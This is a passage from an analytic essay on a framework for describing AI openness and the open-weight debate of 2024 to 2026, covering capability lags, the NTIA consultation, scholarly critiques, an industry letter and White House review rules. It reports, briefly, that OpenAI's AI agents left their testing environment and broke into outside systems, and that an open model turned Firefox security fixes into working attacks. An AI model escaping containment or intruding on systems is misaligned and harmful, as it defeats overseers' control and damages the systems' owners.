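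Defences are improving slowly. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data was ten times more effective at making models resist malicious modification than defences added after training. Removing this material may also remove useful abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update from that November, concluded that technical safeguards for open-weight models "remain immature".

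The marginal risk of a release also depends on how far open models trail closed ones. If defenders can use a closed model months before criminals get an open one that is equally good, they have time to find and fix weaknesses. The delay was shorter for general ability than for hacking in the most recent measurements:

- For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research group's running list of its findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The later gap was 8 points on its capability index, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In September 2026 Mozilla calculated 4.4 months from a different set of tests.
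- For hacking, AISI found in July 2026 that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months.

These figures don't show a steadily closing gap, partly because the tests differ and closed models sometimes advance in jumps. Public tests may also overstate the abilities of some open models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open one when it came out that June. The model matched a closed model from six months earlier overall, and one from four months earlier on hacking. But on a private software test, which it could not have seen in training, it did much worse than the closed model it had matched on hacking.

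AISI's tests used simulated networks without active defenders, so they don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. They do show that neither the models' own safeguards nor cost was much of an obstacle. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 or $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so attackers also benefit from the lower cost of open models.

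An October 2026 report by Epoch AI is more worrying for downstream controls. Software companies often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Z.ai's newer open model, GLM-5.3, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Updating software promptly is one of the main defences against hacking, but here an open model produced attacks before the update reached users. A closed model might be able to do the same, but its provider would have some chance of noticing.

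Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security incident in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right about different targets, since a technology company can start using a new model within days, while many other organisations will wait for somebody else to protect them.

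The evidence therefore gives little support for a single rule about open weights. The Singapore Consensus expects that some models might enable acute misuse if developers release them openly, while others might seriously hinder science or concentrate power if they stay closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes large differences in capability among the most downloaded open models and recommends openness "grounded in demonstrated safety". For a small model such as Ai2's Olmicro, the marginal risk is probably tiny and the research benefit considerable. The developer of a model with near-frontier hacking ability should have to provide much more evidence of safety before an irreversible release.

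### The November 2024 convening on safety

In their conclusion, Basdevant and colleagues hoped that later work would strengthen the framework with "more information about safety mitigations". Mozilla and Columbia addressed this at a second convening in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. Twelve people spent six weeks writing a 40-page background document for the event, and over 45 people attended. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* lists participants from Google DeepMind and the US AI Safety Institute, so the group was somewhat broader than in February, but it still included no one from OpenAI or Anthropic. The French government co-sponsored the event ahead of its AI Action Summit in February 2025.

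The resulting research agenda has five parts:

- Participation: where the public and affected communities should have a say in the design of safety systems.
- Content safety classifiers: how to build filters that developers can adapt to different languages, media and uses.
- Safety tools for open systems: which tools exist, which are missing, and how developers can find the right ones.
- Agents: how to make systems safe when they take actions as well as produce text. Participants considered agents that choose a babysitter or book a holiday, where several harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful result.
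- Definitions of harm: what governments and large companies leave out when they define safety, such as military use and effects on people who never use the system.

The proceedings cover practical safeguards much more fully than the first paper. François and colleagues match tools to types of harm and to stages of work, from collecting data to monitoring a finished product, and record the gaps. For example, filters for child abuse images mostly recognise images that investigators have already catalogued, so they miss newly generated ones. Other content filters mainly handle English text in chatbots. Mozilla and Columbia have since launched ROOST, a project to develop and maintain open source safety tools.

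The authors limited the proceedings to unintentional harm and misuse by people with little skill. They reasoned that the debate over openness had focused on malicious people and neglected careless deployment, which they consider responsible for many of today's most pressing risks. This scope is sensible for a guide for developers, but it means the proceedings hardly address the main objection to the first paper, which concerns capable people who want to cause harm.

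In their comparison of earlier overviews of open-weight safety, Casper and colleagues mark the proceedings as omitting tests of models after tampering, staged deployment, and methods for tracing where a model came from and where it has spread. Tampering tests would help a developer decide whether to release weights at all, and staged deployment would let the developer reconsider before the decision became permanent.

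## Reception in the debate over open-weight models

People have cited the convening's framework more often than they have applied it, either by describing a real release part by part or by basing a rule or argument on such a description. Scholars have developed the general approach more than governments have, but mostly without building on the paper itself. The public debate in 2026 was almost entirely about weights, even when the framework's sponsors took part.

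### The 2024 consultation in Washington

In his executive order on AI, President Biden told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to review the risks and benefits of open-weight models and recommend a policy. The NTIA's request for comments drew 362 responses, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Mozilla, Hugging Face, Meta and the Center for Democracy and Technology cited the convening in their responses.

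These organisations could cite the event but not the finished framework, because the paper came out more than six weeks after NTIA (2024) announced, on 5 April, that it had more than 300 comments. All four had people at the workshop or among the paper's authors, so these were participants using the event to support their case, which is weaker evidence than adoption by an outsider would be.

The submissions also drew on other sources. Hugging Face (2024) based its comments on its experience running an open platform for AI systems. The OSI joined the letter that Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology drafted, and promoted its process for defining open source AI in a separate letter.

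NTIA concluded in a July 2024 report that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights" for the time being. Instead, it wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence about specific risks and be ready to act. The AI Alliance, a coalition launched by IBM and Meta, quoted NTIA's conclusion with approval. Public Knowledge, a consumer rights group, praised the report's attention to marginal risk and agreed that many arguments for restricting weights lacked concrete evidence.

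This outcome suited the convening's sponsors, but there is little sign that their framework produced it. The most obvious overlap is marginal risk, an idea from earlier work by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere. Stanford and Princeton researchers also sent NTIA their own comments. Before the workshop met, NTIA had already written a request for comments that treated openness as a matter of degree. It distinguished "fully closed" and "highly restricted" models from increasingly open ones, and asked about other components as well as weights.

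The part-by-part approach seems to have had the least influence. In *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 Wisconsin Law Review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma call NTIA's report the most thorough policy document on the topic but criticize it for dealing almost entirely with the risks of releasing weights. In NTIA's defence, the president had asked it about weights. The article makes the same criticism of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which equates "open source" with "open weight".

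### The Open Source Initiative's response

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) called the paper "a welcome addition to the process" in *Exploring openness in AI*, a post published the week the paper appeared. The OSI approved of treating safeguards, licences and documents as attributes instead of components. It also stressed that the convening had not set out to define open source AI, which left that job to the OSI.

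The OSI's director, Stefano Maffulli, co-wrote the paper, so this was not an independent review. The post itself referred to a collaboration of "like-minded individuals". The OSI used the MOF's list of components for its own definition instead.

The OSI hasn't relied on the framework in its later campaigning either. In September 2026 it joined a group led by Carnegie Mellon University in calling for more American open models, arguing that they increase competition, lower costs and give users local control. The OSI's announcement, *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), distinguishes open source AI from open-weight models but doesn't mention the convening.

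### What scholars made of it

Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, cite the framework once, as one of three works that favour treating openness as a matter of degree, with several parts. For their own, much broader study, they collected 224,123 abstracts of papers with "open" or "openness" in the title, used software to sort them into 80 topics, and picked out 98 concepts, including open access, open markets, open circuits and open fractures. They then gathered at least five formal definitions of each concept and looked for common themes.

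Paris and colleagues found three ways of defining openness. A definition can describe properties of the thing itself, such as whether a model comes with a model card; what people can do with it, such as study or modify it; or the effects people hope for, such as transparency. The OSI's definition and the MOF, they observe, concentrate on what people can do, which they see as a problem for two reasons. Most people could not study a large AI system properly even if they had every component, and being able to inspect a model doesn't mean anyone will audit it. They recommend that a definition of open AI cover properties, actions and effects together.

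This criticism applies less to the convening's paper than to the other two. The paper covers properties, actions and effects, but it mostly lacks the connections between them that Paris and colleagues ask for. Their survey also supports a complaint that the paper is unbalanced, since it lists fifteen benefits of openness and few drawbacks. Discussions of AI tend to assume that openness is good, whereas in other fields it often means exposure, as with a wound or a leaking boundary.

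But if the definition included effects, such as whether somebody had audited the model, a developer could release everything and still not have a fully open model because no outsider had chosen to audit it. It seems better to record the effects separately and check whether they happen.

In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) criticise the general practice of assessing openness by checking whether data, code, weights, documents and licences are available. They draw on system safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to interactions among people, machines and institutions as well as to broken parts. They cite the convening's paper only for the point that AI systems have different components from ordinary software.

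They illustrate this with an imaginary organisation that releases a language model for a minority dialect, with its weights, code, training data and documentation, under a licence that lets anyone change it. On a checklist the release would do very well. The community might still get little from it, for several reasons:

- Local developers may not be able to afford the computing power to adapt the model.
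- People may not know that "open source" means they are allowed to change it.
- Discussions and resources may never appear in their dialect.
- Somebody else may own the training data and close later versions of it.
- Local institutions may adapt the model once, then lack the money or staff to maintain it.

Paris and Rismani call such cases "failures of openness" and want developers to look for them before release.

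This is a good objection to the convening's framework in particular. If a model's safety depends on how and where people use it, as Basdevant and colleagues argue, it is odd to judge its openness from the released parts alone. The framework covers the product and the infrastructure, so it would record a dependence on expensive chips, but it leaves out the skills, money and language of the people who receive the model.

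François and co-authors would probably reply that the framework was meant to describe openness, not prescribe it. *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 journal version of the paper, offers "a descriptive framework" on which others can base normative definitions, and describes its omission of a definitive list of requirements as intentional. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants a threshold for what counts as open, but a weaker one to Paris and Rismani, who object that the description leaves out factors that decide whether openness works.

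A better reply is that a general-purpose model has no single audience. The developer of the imaginary dialect model could investigate the needs of one community, but a developer releasing a model to the whole world could not do this for everyone. A list of released components would at least be the same for every reader. Paris and Rismani have also not tried their method on a real release.

### A rival taxonomy in law

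Nobel and colleagues come closest to the convening's approach. They argue that policymakers should ask what is open, how open it is and for what purpose, and they divide AI into eight components, each with its own spectrum of openness. They present this as a novel taxonomy. Two long footnotes survey earlier work on openness, including that of Solaiman, White and colleagues, and Paris and colleagues, but neither lists the convening's paper. The overlap is considerable:

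| Component in *Untangling AI Openness* | Nearest part of the convening's framework |
|---|---|
| Compute, including electricity | Infrastructure, such as chips and drivers |
| Data | Datasets |
| Source code | Code |
| Model weights | Weights |
| System prompts | Product layer |
| Operational controls and records | Safeguards and documentation |
| Application layer | Product layer, such as the interface and telemetry |
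| Human layer | No separate part |

The article therefore overstates the novelty of its division into parts, but it does add things the convening left out, including electricity. Data centres in some regions wait five to seven years for a grid connection, and a researcher with all of a model's data and code still can't retrain it without power.

Nobel and colleagues describe degrees of openness within each component. For weights, these run from closed models such as Anthropic's Claude, through Meta's Llama, whose licence requires companies with over 700 million monthly users to request separate permission, to DeepSeek's R1, which anyone may modify and use commercially. For system prompts, they contrast Anthropic and xAI, which publish theirs, with OpenAI and Google, which don't. The examples illustrate a spectrum rather than a fixed scale, but they help readers compare two releases more than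 the convening's final paper does.

They also connect the components to liability, competition, intellectual property and trade law, and to government support. The convening had mostly left this to its short policy readout. They want the distinctions because, they argue, banning openness becomes a realistic option if lawmakers see it as a single choice. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by the governor in 2024, which would have imposed duties after release that developers of open-weight frontier models could not meet.

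Dividing a system into parts, as the convening's framework does, gives legislators more things to regulate but does not settle whether a developer should publish the weights of a dangerous model.

The press had not taken up the finer distinctions either, at least by early 2025. In *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics*, Paris, Guo and Moon studied 223 articles published between January 2020 and March 2025 in six newspapers from the United States, France and China. They found inaccurate terms, misleading information and coverage that presented AI as either open or closed. The convening's paper had been out for only ten months when that period ended, so the study is better evidence of the problem the paper was meant to solve than of its success.

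### The breach and the open letter of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents left their intended testing environment and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. According to Columbia IGP, Hugging Face could not work out the extent of the intrusion with closed American models, and turned to a Chinese open-weight model to analyse and contain it. People on both sides of the debate could cite the incident, because the attacking agents came from a company whose strongest models are closed and the defenders relied on a model that anyone, including an attacker, could download.

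At about the same time, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the leading American models. Technology executives feared that the US government would ban Chinese open models, and Fortune (2026) reported that several spoke out against a ban. On 24 July, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla.

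Accounts of what prompted the letter differ. Columbia IGP places it "in the aftermath of this breach", while Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) says Kimi K3 triggered it. The letter mentions neither. Both probably mattered, but the letter's emphasis on competition and American leadership fits the Kimi K3 explanation better.

The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, prevent dependence on one supplier and help defenders keep up with attackers. They admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say closed models can also fail or be misused in ways outsiders can't detect, so the government should avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also want it to pay for shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods.

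The letter never mentions the convening's framework, which would have made it more accurate. Its writers define open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run", and credit them with the transparency of open source software. Weights with a permissive licence may well be enough to avoid dependence on a supplier, but they don't provide that transparency. The writers treat datasets and evaluation methods as things for the government to fund, and don't ask the signatories to release their own.

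Mozilla's signature is the most telling because it co-hosted the convening. In its article on the journal version, Mozilla complains that much of the policy debate treats open source AI "as a monolith", but the letter it signed largely treats it that way too. A short letter with hundreds of signatories has to be simple, and this one was about weights. Still, if the framework's sponsor leaves it out of its most prominent policy statement, others have little reason to mention it.

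### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Critics accused it of protecting its closed models from competition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic wanted to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

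Amodei also questioned the claim that open models help defenders as much as attackers. He argued that a capable model might let someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted developers to test for such risks before release.

His proposals depend on what a model can do, not on the framework's distinctions. A model with dangerous abilities would need testing whether or not its developer published the training data. The framework records which parts of a model are available but not how capable the model is, and of the framework's gaps, this one matters most to critics of open release. The convening could accept testing as one of several safeguards, but somebody else would have to decide which abilities require it.

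### The journal version

The revised paper, *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence: Toward a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, appeared during this dispute in Communications of the ACM, a leading computing magazine. François is now the first author. The paper's main position has not changed. François and her co-authors say they want the conversation to move "beyond a narrow focus on model weights". The four main points in Columbia's summary (the system stack, degrees of openness, shared vocabulary and safety in context) were all in the 2024 paper.

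In 2024 the framework was offered to people defining open source AI. Two years later Columbia IGP presented it as an answer to the arguments over the breach, the letter and competition with China, and called precise definitions "essential for sound policy and strategy". Mozilla stressed that regulators and developers could use it to weigh tradeoffs case by case. It also praised the people who wrote it for having long argued that open approaches can make AI safer and more democratic. That record will appeal to readers who already agree with them but gives others a reason for caution.

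Columbia's article misdefines training data as "the code used to train and operate systems", apparently through an editing slip. It also presents the July letter's call for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" as the signatories' alternative to restricting open models. In the letter, that phrase refers to measures against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models. The signatories asked the government to deal with those companies without restricting distillation in general.

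### What Washington decided

Within two weeks of the letter, the White House settled part of the question by exempting American companies' open-weight models from government review. President Trump had signed an executive order in June under which the government would test powerful models before release, and officials discussed the guidelines with AI companies on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026) reports in The Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the guidelines cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Developers submit these models voluntarily, although executives thought it risky to refuse.

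Hess (2026) noted the next day, in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, that the White House had no plans to publish the guidelines. Later that month the White House issued a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open-weight AI was not on it. The letter's signatories had avoided a new review but had not persuaded the government to name open weights a strategic priority.

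The exemption depends on a single component, the model's weights. If two American companies built equally capable models and only one published its weights, only the other would face a review, whatever either company disclosed about its data, tests or safeguards. The convening's paper argues against basing policy on a single component in this way, although this exemption favours open models.

The exemption is also hard to justify on safety grounds, since a missed test does more lasting damage when nobody can recall the weights. The best defence of it is that open models have trailed closed ones by some months, so the government will usually have tested similar abilities already. That defence depends on the gap lasting, and it would also fail if an American company released the weights of a frontier model. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks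 of Open-Weight Models* that trade rules can still reduce the risks, but only at the right choke points.
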